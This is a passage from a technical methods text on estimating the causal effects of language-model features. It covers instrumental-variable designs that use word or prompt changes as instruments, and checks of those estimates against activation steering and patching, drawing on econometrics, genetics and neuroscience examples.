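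The same caution applies to a bias test in which Chatzi and colleagues had models invent census records and then changed each person's sex. With shared noise, most of the men in Llama 3 8B's records would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women. The average change in income is a sound estimate of the edit's effect on that model's records, but the claim that this holds for most of the men depends on the choice of sampler.

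## Using a word or prompt change as an instrument for a feature

To estimate the effect of military service on earnings, Angrist divided the draft lottery's effect on earnings by its effect on the chance of serving. A researcher studying a language model could similarly divide a word's effect on the outcome by its effect on a feature. The result is correct only if the word affects the outcome solely through that feature (the exclusion restriction), which is hard to defend when one word changes many features at once.

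### Dividing one effect by another

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, works through an experiment on flu vaccination. The researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Vaccination was about 12 percentage points more common among patients whose doctors got the letter, and flu-related hospital visits were about 1.5 points less common. If the letter prevented hospital visits only by getting more people vaccinated, then vaccination reduced visits by 1.5/0.12, or about 12.5 points, among the patients whose vaccination depended on the letter. (The standard error was 9 points, so the true effect could be zero.)

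For a language model, let $Z$ be 1 if the text contains a chosen word and 0 if it contains the alternative. Let $F$ be the feature's value and $Y$ the outcome. The ratio estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[F \mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[F \mid Z=0]}$$

The numerator is the effect of the text, which repeated sampling already gives. The denominator, or "first stage", is the word's effect on the feature.

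Hernán and Robins (2006) explain in *Instruments for Causal Inference* that instruments can give the right answer even when nobody has measured the confounders, but only if several strong conditions hold. The usual list of these conditions comes from *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), which appeared in a statistics journal in 1996.

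| Condition | Meaning for a sampled word | Can a researcher check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing that affects the feature or the outcome also affects which word the decoder picks | True by design within a block |
| Relevance | The word changes the feature | Yes, by measuring the feature |
| Monotonicity | The word doesn't raise the feature in some cases and lower it in others | Often |
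| Exclusion | The word affects the outcome only through the feature | Only some violations are detectable |

The decoder's random draws guarantee independence within a block, and a researcher who pools blocks can weight by the known token probabilities. With a prompt edit, the researcher can choose the version at random or run every prompt in both versions.

Relevance is easy to measure, but the instrument's usefulness depends on where the feature is measured. At the word's own position, the text fixes the feature's value, so in a block with two possible words the ratio equals the slope from an ordinary regression of the outcome on the feature. The instrument then only changes the units. It is more useful when other things also affect the feature, for example when a researcher averages the feature over the next 50 tokens or makes one edit to many different prompts. An ordinary regression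 would use all the variation in the feature, including the confounded part, while the ratio uses only the part that comes from the word or edit.

If monotonicity fails, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose adding the word "hypothetically" turns a harm feature on in 30% of prompts and off in 20%, which gives a first stage of 0.1. The feature raises the refusal rate by 20 points in the first group and by 40 points in the second. Adding the word then changes the overall refusal rate by $0.3\times0.2-0.2\times0.4=-0.02$. Dividing by the first stage gives an estimated effect of −0.2, even though the feature increases refusals in both groups.

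A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with both words, compare the feature, and exclude prompts where it moves the wrong way. Researchers can't do this with people, because they can't see which way each individual would have responded. The method works if the feature is computed before any further sampling. Otherwise, the researcher can compare only averages over many continuations.

Randomising the instrument doesn't guarantee exclusion. Imbens points out that the lottery could have affected the later earnings of men who never served, because some may have avoided military service by staying in education or leaving the country. Similarly, the flu letter may have led doctors to advise patients on avoiding infection.

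In a transformer, later positions can attend to the word at every layer. If the feature is in layer 20, the word can also affect later text through the 19 layers below and through everything else in layer 20. Exclusion requires that none of these other routes affect the outcome. The feature may also change at several positions. If a word raises it for 50 tokens and a researcher measures only the first, the ratio attributes the effect of all 50 to the first.

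### How a small direct effect becomes a large bias

In this invented example, a word raises a feature by 0.5 and the outcome rate by 0.30, so the ratio estimate is 0.6 per unit of the feature. But 0.15 of the rise in the outcome rate is a direct effect of the word that doesn't go through the feature. Only the remaining 0.15 does, so the feature's true effect is $0.15/0.5=0.3$ per unit. A second word has the same direct effect on the outcome but raises the feature by only 0.05.

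| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the feature | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Change in the outcome through the feature | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| Change in the outcome by other routes | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Total change in the outcome | 0.300 | 0.165 |
| Ratio estimate | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| True effect per unit | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The general rule follows from two equations. Let $\pi$ be the word's effect on the feature, $\beta$ the feature's effect on the outcome, and $\gamma$ the word's direct effect on the outcome:

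$$F = a + \pi Z + \nu, \qquad Y = c + \beta F + \gamma Z + \varepsilon$$

Changing $Z$ from 0 to 1 changes the feature by $\pi$ on average and the outcome by $\beta\pi+\gamma$. The ratio estimate is therefore

$$\frac{\beta\pi+\gamma}{\pi} = \beta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

The bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage, which is 0.3 for the first word and 3 for the second. More runs don't reduce this bias. An ordinary regression has a different bias, from confounding, which may well be smaller.

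Researchers can still draw conclusions if they can limit the direct effect. Suppose it lies between 0 and 0.20. With the first word, the feature's effect is then between $(0.30-0.20)/0.5=0.2$ and 0.6. With the second, it is between −0.7 and 3.3, so even the sign is uncertain. The sign of an estimate is certain only if the direct effect is smaller than the word's total effect.

### Checks that can expose a direct effect

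To check whether a word affects the outcome only through the feature, a researcher can look at prompts where the word doesn't change the feature. If the word still changes the outcome there, it must affect the outcome some other way. Economists used this idea to question rainfall as an instrument for income in studies of conflict. Dams protect farm incomes from dry weather, but rainfall predicted conflict about as well in places with dams as in places without them. The check suits language models well because a researcher can see which prompts leave the feature unchanged. However, the word's direct effect may be different in prompts where the feature does change.

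Another check applies if the feature and the outcome are each either on or off. If the word affects the outcome only through the feature, it can change the outcome only in cases where it switches the feature, so its effect on the outcome can't be larger than its effect on the feature. The second word in the example would fail this check because it changes the outcome by 0.165 and the feature by only 0.05. The first word would pass, despite its large direct effect.

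The flu data allow a finer version of the test. If the letter affected health only by adding vaccinations, patients who were both vaccinated and hospitalised should be at least as common with the letter as without it. They were less common, at 2.11% with the letter and 2.16% without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Imbens also warns that no test is certain to detect every kind of violation, however large the sample.

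According to *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026), the conditions on assignment, monotonicity and exclusion together are equivalent to full mediation in a randomised trial. For a language model, this means assuming that the feature carries all of the word's effect, but how much it carries is usually one of the things a researcher wants to find out.

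### Which prompts the estimate describes

In the flu experiment, about 19% of patients would have been vaccinated with or without the letter, and 69% would not have been vaccinated either way. The remaining 12% would have been vaccinated only if they received the letter. The ratio estimates the average effect for this 12% only, which Imbens and Angrist (1994) called a local average treatment effect. For all patients together, the data and the four conditions allow any average effect between −24 and +64 percentage points.

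For a harm feature, the equivalent group is the prompts where the wording determines whether the feature switches on. The estimate doesn't cover openly dangerous requests, where the feature may be on regardless of wording, or harmless ones, where it stays off. An investigator therefore can't assume that the estimate applies to an incident in which the feature was strongly active.

Most features vary in degree. *Two Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* extends the analysis to treatments of varying intensity. In a simple linear case where the word raises the feature by $\pi_b$ in prompt $b$ and the feature's effect there is $\beta_b$, running each prompt equally often gives

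$$\frac{\sum_b \pi_b\,\beta_b}{\sum_b \pi_b}$$

Suppose the word raises the feature by 0.8 in one prompt, where each unit of the feature raises the outcome by 0.1, and by 0.2 in another, where each unit raises the outcome by 0.6. The plain average of the two effects is 0.35, but the instrumental-variable estimate is $(0.08+0.12)/1.0=0.2$. A different word could give a different estimate without either being wrong.

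The economist Angus Deaton wrote that he found such local effects hard to make sense of, because the instrument determines which group they describe, rather than the researcher's question. Imbens compares them to a medical trial that enrolled only men, and thinks researchers should report the result for men and acknowledge that it may not hold for women. Deaton's objection is weaker for language models, because a researcher can list the prompts in which the feature changed and look at what they have in common.

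### Several wordings at once

Researchers can combine many tokens or rewordings with two-stage least squares. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) gives the standard equations, which can be adapted to blocks. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ has wording $j$, and let $B(i)$ be its block. The first stage predicts the feature from the wording, and the second relates the outcome to that prediction:

$$F_i = a_{B(i)} + \sum_j \pi_j Z_{ij} + \nu_i$$

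$$Y_i = c_{B(i)} + \beta\,\hat F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The prediction $\hat F_i$ varies only between blocks and between wordings. The terms $c_{B(i)}$ absorb the differences between blocks, which leaves those between wordings. A researcher who ran two ordinary regressions by hand would get the wrong standard errors, which software for the method corrects.

The method amounts to fitting a line on a graph where each wording is a point, with its effect on the feature on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome, $\rho_j$, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the estimate. When the original prompt has many more runs than any rewording, the line passes very close to the origin.

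With more than one wording, a researcher can test whether the points agree on a single slope. This is an overidentification test. If $s_j$ is the standard error of $\hat\rho_j$, the researcher has measured the feature precisely and the original prompt has many runs, the statistic is approximately

$$Q = \sum_j \frac{(\hat\rho_j-\hat\beta\,\pi_j)^2}{s_j^2}$$

With five valid wordings and one common effect, $Q$ exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time. A large value suggests that some wordings affect the outcome directly, but it could also mean that different wordings change the feature in different prompts, where its effect differs. A small value doesn't prove that the wordings are valid, because they may all have the same bias.

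### Weak instruments

Imbens describes a famous warning against using too many weak instruments. Angrist and Krueger (1991) used quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings, since compulsory schooling laws gave people born in different quarters slightly different amounts of education. To get more precise estimates, Angrist and Krueger combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth, which produced many more instruments. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995) later replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, which made the instruments meaningless, but the method still produced apparently precise estimates of the return to schooling.

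The same thing could happen with a long list of tokens and only a few runs of each. Suppose the feature's true average varies between tokens with variance $\tau^2$, and its value varies between runs of the same token with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $b$ be the confounded slope that a regression would find among runs of one token. With $n$ runs per token and many tokens, the two-stage estimate is roughly

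$$\frac{\tau^2\beta + (\sigma^2/n)\,b}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

If the typical difference between tokens is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the confounded slope has 83% of the weight with 20 runs per token and 9% with 1,000.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the feature in one batch of runs and the outcome in another. Chance errors in the two batches are unrelated, so noise biases the estimate towards zero instead of towards the confounded slope. In the example with 20 runs per token, the estimate would be about 17% of the true effect, which is still poor but less likely to create a false finding. Measuring the feature at the end of the prompt is better, because its value for each wording is then exact apart from rounding.

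Anderson–Rubin intervals remain valid however weak the instrument is. The researcher picks a possible effect $b$, subtracts $b$ times the feature from every outcome, and tests whether the remainder differs between wordings. The interval consists of every $b$ for which the test detects no difference. It becomes very wide, or even infinite, if the wordings barely change the feature. These intervals account for noise but don't correct for direct effects of the wording on the outcome.

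### Methods from genetics that allow some direct effects

Geneticists have worked on direct effects for years because their instruments often have them. In Mendelian randomisation, they use inherited gene variants as instruments. For example, variants that raise cholesterol can help estimate its effect on heart disease. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* that such variants often affect disease through other biological pathways, which is called horizontal pleiotropy. Independence can also fail, for instance because people of different ancestry differ in both their genes and their health. Sampled tokens don't have this independence problem within a block, but like gene variants, they often affect the outcome through other pathways.

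Several methods replace strict exclusion with a weaker assumption. In terms of wordings:

- **MR-Egger** doesn't force the fitted line through the origin. The point where it crosses the vertical axis estimates the average direct effect. It assumes that the direct effects are unrelated to how strongly each wording changes the feature.
- **The weighted median** calculates a separate ratio for each wording and takes the middle one, with precise ratios counting for more. It assumes that wordings with no direct effect hold more than half the weight.
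- **Mode-based methods** look for the value around which most ratios cluster. They assume that the largest group of wordings with similar ratios is the valid one.

The table below shows how these assumptions matter. In this invented example, five wordings raise a feature by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the feature's true effect is 0.30 per unit. There is no sampling noise, and the median counts each wording equally. In the third row, only the wordings that raise the feature by 0.1 and 0.4 have direct effects.

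| Direct effects on the outcome | Two-stage least squares | MR-Egger | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.06 for every wording | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 for two of the five | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 times the change in the feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MR-Egger recovers the feature's true effect when every wording has the same direct effect. With prompts, this direct effect might be the effect of making any edit at all. Rewrites that preserve the meaning and leave the feature unchanged measure it directly, much like the paraphrase baselines Yang and colleagues used. The median estimator works better when most wordings are valid instruments and a few are not.

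The last row shows what correlated features would produce, and none of the methods helps there. Suppose every wording that raises a harm feature also raises a separate refusal feature by half as much, and the outcome rises by 0.3 per unit of the harm feature and 0.4 per unit of the refusal feature. Each wording then gives a ratio of $0.3+0.5\times0.4=0.5$. With 1,000 runs per wording and outcomes near 50%, the overidentification test would detect the problems in the second and third rows more than 80% of the time. In the last row, it would reject only at its false-alarm rate, because every wording gives the same wrong ratio.

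A researcher who measures both features can include both in the second stage, but only if some wordings change them in different proportions. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about learning concepts from varied texts. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't recover either one separately.

### Instruments in neuroscience

In optogenetics, neuroscientists give neurons light-sensitive proteins so that light can make them fire. A wide beam stimulates many neurons at once, so if another neuron then fires, any of the stimulated neurons could have caused it. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) therefore rules out the light itself as an instrument for estimating one neuron's influence on another.

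They use the refractory period instead, the brief time after a neuron fires when it can't fire again. If neuron B happens to fire just before a pulse of light, it can't respond to the pulse, while its neighbours do. The researchers compare neuron C's activity after pulses B couldn't respond to with its activity after pulses B could, then divide the difference in C's activity by the difference in B's. Because B's earlier firing may reflect the state of the whole network, they also subtract a reference measurement of C's activity.

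In one simulation, light stimulated neurons A and B, but only B was connected to C. A common method based on correlations between spikes wrongly found that A also influenced C. Using the instrument distinguished B's influence from A's lack of influence, and the combined method also did better than simpler ones in larger simulated networks. Lepperød and colleagues tested the method on simulations because they were not aware of any clean recordings where the true connections were also known.

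The design worked because the refractory period affected one neuron without affecting its neighbours. A sampled word is more like the wide beam of light because it affects many features at once, and language models have no refractory period.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for mapping how strongly neurons in a fly's brain affect one another. Randomly varying lasers would drive selected neurons and serve as the instruments. Exclusion is plausible because the light acts only through neurons with the light-sensitive protein. In a simulation of two unconnected neurons that shared a slowly drifting input, the instrument estimate converged on zero, while ordinary regression showed a false link however much data was used.

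Precision was a bigger problem for the whole brain. Pospisil and colleagues simulated the fly's 121,327 connected neurons and stimulated one of them. The estimates were right on average, but even with the longest simulated recording, they were too noisy to explain any of the variation in the true effects. The researchers then used the fly brain's known wiring, in which only about 0.01% of neuron pairs have a synapse, to assume in advance that unconnected neurons were unlikely to affect each other directly. This reduced the squared error at least tenfold.

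### Prospects for language model features

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use a sampled word or a prompt edit as an instrument for a feature inside a language model. The closest examples involve image classifiers. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) studies images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. Its instrument is the change in the network's features between the original image and the altered one. The paper defends the exclusion assumption by arguing that this change carries no relevant information without the original features, but this argument doesn't test the assumption. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because attackers usually design such alterations to exploit a particular network.

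*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) also uses instruments, on the grounds that the confounders behind such errors are impractical to observe. Both papers aim to make classifiers more robust rather than to explain a particular decision.

In work on text, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats a model's instruction, written reasoning and answer as three causal variables. The instruction would not be a valid instrument for the reasoning, because a model can also answer directly from the instruction, which violates the exclusion restriction.

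*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes an alternative to instruments for studying how one concept in a text, such as a respectful tone, affects an outcome. Sood uses pairs of texts that differ mainly in that concept to find the direction in activation space that goes with it. Sood then splits each activation into its position along that direction and a remainder, and estimates the effect of the position while controlling for the remainder. This could block direct routes that run through the remainder, but the method needs texts with similar remainders and different positions, so it may run into the overlap failure.

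A researcher could also use Sood's checks to choose instruments. These test whether the direction stays the same in different halves of the data and whether it also tracks nuisances such as length. The researcher could similarly calculate how much of each rewording's effect on the activations lies along the chosen feature's direction. A rewording that mostly changes the activations along other directions would be a poor candidate.

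The design would be more convincing with many unrelated rewordings than with one. Suppose a researcher tests 40, including synonyms, translations and changes of format. Some raise a harm feature, some lower it and some don't change it. Suppose also that the refusal rate changes in proportion to the feature, and stays the same when the feature does. Any explanation other than the feature would then need another property that changed in nearly the same proportion across all 40 rewordings. Measuring the feature at the end of a prompt takes one pass through the network, so the researcher could screen thousands of rewordings before sampling any responses, and keep those that barely change other known features.

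The meaning of the text often changes in the same proportion as the feature. Most wordings that raise a harm feature also make the request sound more harmful, and the network may represent that harm in several places that would all change together. Even a probe that has no effect on the rest of the network could then pass every check in the example with 40 rewordings.

Wordings that change the feature by accident would be better instruments. For example, an unusual name or formatting mark might activate a harm feature without making the request more harmful. But such wordings are probably weak instruments because their effects on the feature are small, so any direct effect on the outcome adds more bias. With a first stage of 0.05, a direct effect of 2 percentage points adds a bias of 0.4. Wordings that change the feature strongly usually also change the meaning of the request.

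Economists use instruments largely because they can't run the experiment they want. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that neural networks are almost the opposite case, because researchers know the whole causal model, can intervene quickly and repeatedly, and can read every variable at once. An instrument estimate may therefore be most useful as a prediction to test by intervening. If the estimate from 40 wordings is 0.3 per unit of the feature, steering the feature by a small amount in the same prompts should change the outcome at about that rate. A much smaller change would suggest that the wordings affected the outcome mainly through routes other than the feature.

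## Checking the result against steering and patching

Steering or patching is a fair test of an estimate from unedited runs if it uses the same feature, prefix and outcome, and moves the feature no further than it moves in those runs.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher reads a feature from the activation $h$ along a direction $v$ of length one, so that its value is $F = v\cdot h$. Within blocks, the outcome changes with the feature at a rate of

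$$b_{\text{nat}} = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f_{B(i)})(y_i-\bar y_{B(i)})}{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f_{B(i)})^2}$$

The steering estimate needs the same units. The researcher picks a low value $f_L$ and a high value $f_H$ from the unedited runs, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and sets the feature to each in turn. To set it to a value $f^*$, they change the activation to

$$h' = h + (f^* - v\cdot h)\,v$$

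The steering estimate is then

$$b_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(F=f_H)]-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(F=f_L)]}{f_H-f_L}$$

In patching, $f^*$ is the feature's value in another run. Patching only this component changes only the chosen feature, while patching the whole vector also copies everything else the vector encodes about the other run's text, which is close to swapping the text itself.

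The text must also stay the same. If the natural estimate uses the first 35 tokens after a fork, the researcher should keep those tokens, edit the feature there, and let the model sample the rest. Steering from the fork onwards would change the 35 tokens, so the result would include the effect of the new words. Choosing sentences by their probe score has the same drawback. For a feature at the end of the prompt, the natural estimate has to come from near-identical prompts.

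In an invented example, the feature ranges from 1 to 3, and the misbehaviour rate rises with it from 20% to 50%, or 15 points per unit. When a researcher sets the feature to 1 and then to 3 in the same texts, the rate rises from 32% to 38%, or 3 points per unit. If both estimates are accurate, the feature itself accounts for about a fifth of the association. Detecting a 6-point difference reliably would take about 1,000 continuations at each setting.

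Most steering adds a fixed vector instead, which makes it hard to keep activations within their normal range. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, studied features that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They raised each feature by one, two or four of its standard deviations on the test prompts where it was already most active. The larger increases probably pushed features above any value they reach in unedited runs.

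Using the same prefixes matters because one vector can have opposite effects in different prompts. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a vector built to favour correct answers favoured incorrect ones on questions where the model already gave the incorrect answers more probability.

The comparison also needs a control, because any large enough shift in the activations changes behaviour. One option is to shift them equally far in a random direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) instead measure how much each edit changes next-token predictions on unrelated sentences, and compare directions at strengths where this side effect is equal.

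### Divergent activations and hidden pathways

A feature can stay within its normal range while the activation as a whole becomes abnormal. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this kind of patching eventually produces unnatural activations for almost any shape. They also found that three common ways of editing or reconstructing activations, including adding the difference between two group averages, all produced activations that diverged from the natural distribution.

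Divergence can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $u$ for which $Wu = 0$, the result doesn't change. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. To demonstrate this, Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network that classifies an input as A if the units' total is above zero. The last two rows show what happens after a researcher adds the average difference between A and B inputs to each B input.

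| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered towards A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B inputs into As. The first relies entirely on unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second uses unit 1, as a real A input does. A researcher who saw only the totals would think the vector had worked the same way both times.

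Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation back into the region between natural A inputs. This switches off unit 3, and the network no longer classifies the input as A. But the midpoint between the two A inputs also has a total of zero, so the corrected activation doesn't match a realistic A input either.

An edit can also seem to do nothing in the contexts a researcher tests but change behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues call these dormant changes and advise testing each edit in varied contexts. They also trained edits to stay closer to natural activations. In a language model, this reduced divergence without making the edits less accurate, but they warn that hidden pathways may remain.

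*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curved surface fitted to natural activations produced outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones than steering in a straight line did.

Avoiding divergence completely is probably impossible. The proof in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* applies even to vectors designed to reproduce a natural activation, because the match fails at the next token. But an activation can differ from every natural one by an amount too small to matter, so the size of the divergence is more informative than its existence.

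Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research reported in 2024 that when he rotated a real GPT-2 small activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. If single features behave similarly, a small edit within the normal range may do little by itself, even though the same change matters when related features move with it. Heimersheim also found that moving towards other real activations changed the output sooner, but he later wrote that his choice of baseline might largely explain this.

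### Models that recover from steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can sometimes return to its task while the steering is still on. They asked five models to explain everyday topics while boosting an unrelated feature. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability.

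Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models, and no restarts occurred in 7,892 unsteered responses. These counts exclude any recovery without an explicit restart.

To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. The off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without the model detecting any steering.

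McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether recent on-topic text explained why the model stayed on topic after a restart. Steered responses scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text, and 30.4 when they continued from an on-topic opening of matched length. The text that followed real restarts scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. The unexplained part may be smaller than these scores suggest, because they selected the restarts for having improved but didn't select the comparison responses that way.

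Recovery makes steering look weaker than it is, but a rate of 3.8% can reduce a large measured effect only slightly. A more general problem is that a steered model's later output also depends on the text it has already produced under steering. Over a long response, the measured effect therefore combines the feature's influence with the influence of words that the model might never have written without steering. Measuring the outcome soon after the edit reduces this problem.

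### What an intervention adds

Despite these problems, an intervention can change a feature without changing its usual causes, which natural variation can't do. If a researcher steers a harm feature after the word "Sorry", the word stays in place, so it can't explain any change in the outcome. Even if the edit is unrealistic, a change in the outcome shows that later computation responds to the feature's direction.

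The separation is imperfect because features can share directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out that when they do, adding a vector for one feature also changes others. In its medical tests, 88% of the signal behind the steering vector overlapped with activity that the model needed for the task.

Natural estimates can be confounded, but they don't rely on unrealistic activations. Steering largely avoids confounding but can produce unrealistic activations. Agreement between the two is therefore more convincing than either result alone, especially when the effects match in size, since two unrelated effects will have the same sign half the time.

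### Steering before and after a fork

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined repeated sampling with steering in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They studied Llama-3.2 3B, a small model, on questions where its answer varied. For a chosen answer, they collected 500 responses that ended in it and 500 that ended in another answer. They subtracted the second group's average activation from the first's at each token position and kept the vector that best separated the two groups in new responses, which it did with about 80% accuracy.

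They then added this vector at each position along one response, kept adding it to every later token, and sampled ten continuations. Steering success was the share of continuations that reached the chosen answer with steering minus the share that reached it without steering.

In one example, the model had to work out the percentage profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but the model wrote "loss" at token 114 and then answered "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and hardly at all afterwards. Across positions, the logarithm of steering success correlated at 0.57 with the logarithm of the answer's probability without steering. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer while they are uncertain.

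The correlation describes one answer to one question, and the steering analysis covered only four examples. The roughly 200 positions are also far from independent, because most of the pattern comes from a single drop at token 114. The 95% confidence interval would be 0.47 to 0.66 with 200 independent points, but −0.63 to 0.97 if the response contains only about as much information as five. The study shows that steering can stop working after a fork, but not how strong the relationship is in general.

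Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions each and steered them towards a direction for "unknown". When a model's wrong answers to a question varied from sample to sample, the share of "I don't know" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. When it kept giving the same wrong answer, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points.

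Both results may partly come from measuring effects as changes in probability. If a vector always adds 1 to an answer's log-odds, an answer with a probability of 50% rises by 23 points to 73%, but one at 2% rises by only 3 points to 5%. Comparing effects in log-odds would show whether the model really becomes harder to steer after it commits to an answer.

Zur and colleagues took their steering vector from late positions, where the final answer had probably already appeared in the text. The vector may therefore represent a feature that records the answer, yet adding it earlier still changed the outcome. So successful steering doesn't show that the feature leads to the decision in ordinary runs, where its activation may stay low until the model has written the answer.

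In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues trained probes to predict the distribution of final answers from activations partway through Llama's responses. Probes on Llama's own activations had a KL loss of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes on activations from Gemma-2 2B run on the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave a loss of 0.85. Most of the predictive information was therefore in the text, and Llama's own activations seemed to add some more.

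That gap is an average over ten questions. Gemma is also the smaller model, so its activations may be less informative. Swapping the roles would test this. If Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's answers better than Llama's activations did, each model's activations would probably contain something specific to its own decisions. The researchers tested the probes on other positions in the same responses, where neighbouring tokens have similar activations and outcomes, so testing on new questions would be stricter.

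### Do the best predictors have the largest effects?

A direction can predict a concept well but steer poorly, even when the analysis contains no mistakes. For example, two measurements might share a lot of random noise, while the concept raises only the first. The best probe subtracts most of the second measurement from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore raise the first measurement and lower the second, but the concept doesn't lower the second.

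Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, the directions are proportional to

$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for noise, and a very large one gives the plain difference in averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The plain difference is therefore a better starting point than a trained probe's weights for testing a within-block difference by steering.

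*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that limiting probes to directions with a large influence on later computation made them much better for steering, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Other studies compare association and effect one feature at a time. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Caleb Munigety had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Munigety picked ten features that were each much more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Removing a feature reduced the model's preference for its name, but more selective features tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56).

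With only ten features, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so there may be no relationship. Munigety also measured selectivity as a ratio, which becomes huge when a feature barely activates for the wrong answer. A difference in activation would be easier to compare with a causal effect. Still, high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect. After Munigety removed 15 highly selective features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

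Rewording the prompts reduced the average effect of removing a feature from 0.89 to 0.42 in the model's raw scores, even though the features remained strongly active. A natural estimate from one set of prompts may therefore fail to match a steering test on another, even if the feature looks equally active in both.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined the common practice of steering with the features that score highest on a statistical measure. They built 32 alternative sets, each keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by luck even if all the features were equally useful, so the result mainly suggests that the exact ranking matters little in that range.

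Liu and colleagues attribute this to sparse autoencoders often splitting one concept into several similar features, which can have very different scores but similar steering effects. Adding close neighbours of the high-scoring features improved steering in most of their tests, though often by only a point or two.

The comparison closest to a natural experiment on prompts comes from self-driving cars. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, while keeping the car's route and past motion the same. They measured how each feature responded, then raised the same features directly and measured how much the planned braking changed.

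The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit explained about 3% of the variation in steering effects. Distinguishing 61% from the 50% expected by chance would take about 80 independent features. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to the edits but have little effect on braking. The two measurements also used different scenes, because the steering tests used the scenes where each feature was most active. Steering the features in the edited scenes would be a better test.

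Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that features that predict errors can affect answers without explaining the errors. After they filtered out features that mostly tracked the question's format, steering the rest changed the model's preferences more than steering random active features did. But it rarely changed the final answer, and the direction of the effect was unstable across prompt formats and option orders.

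### What to do when the results disagree

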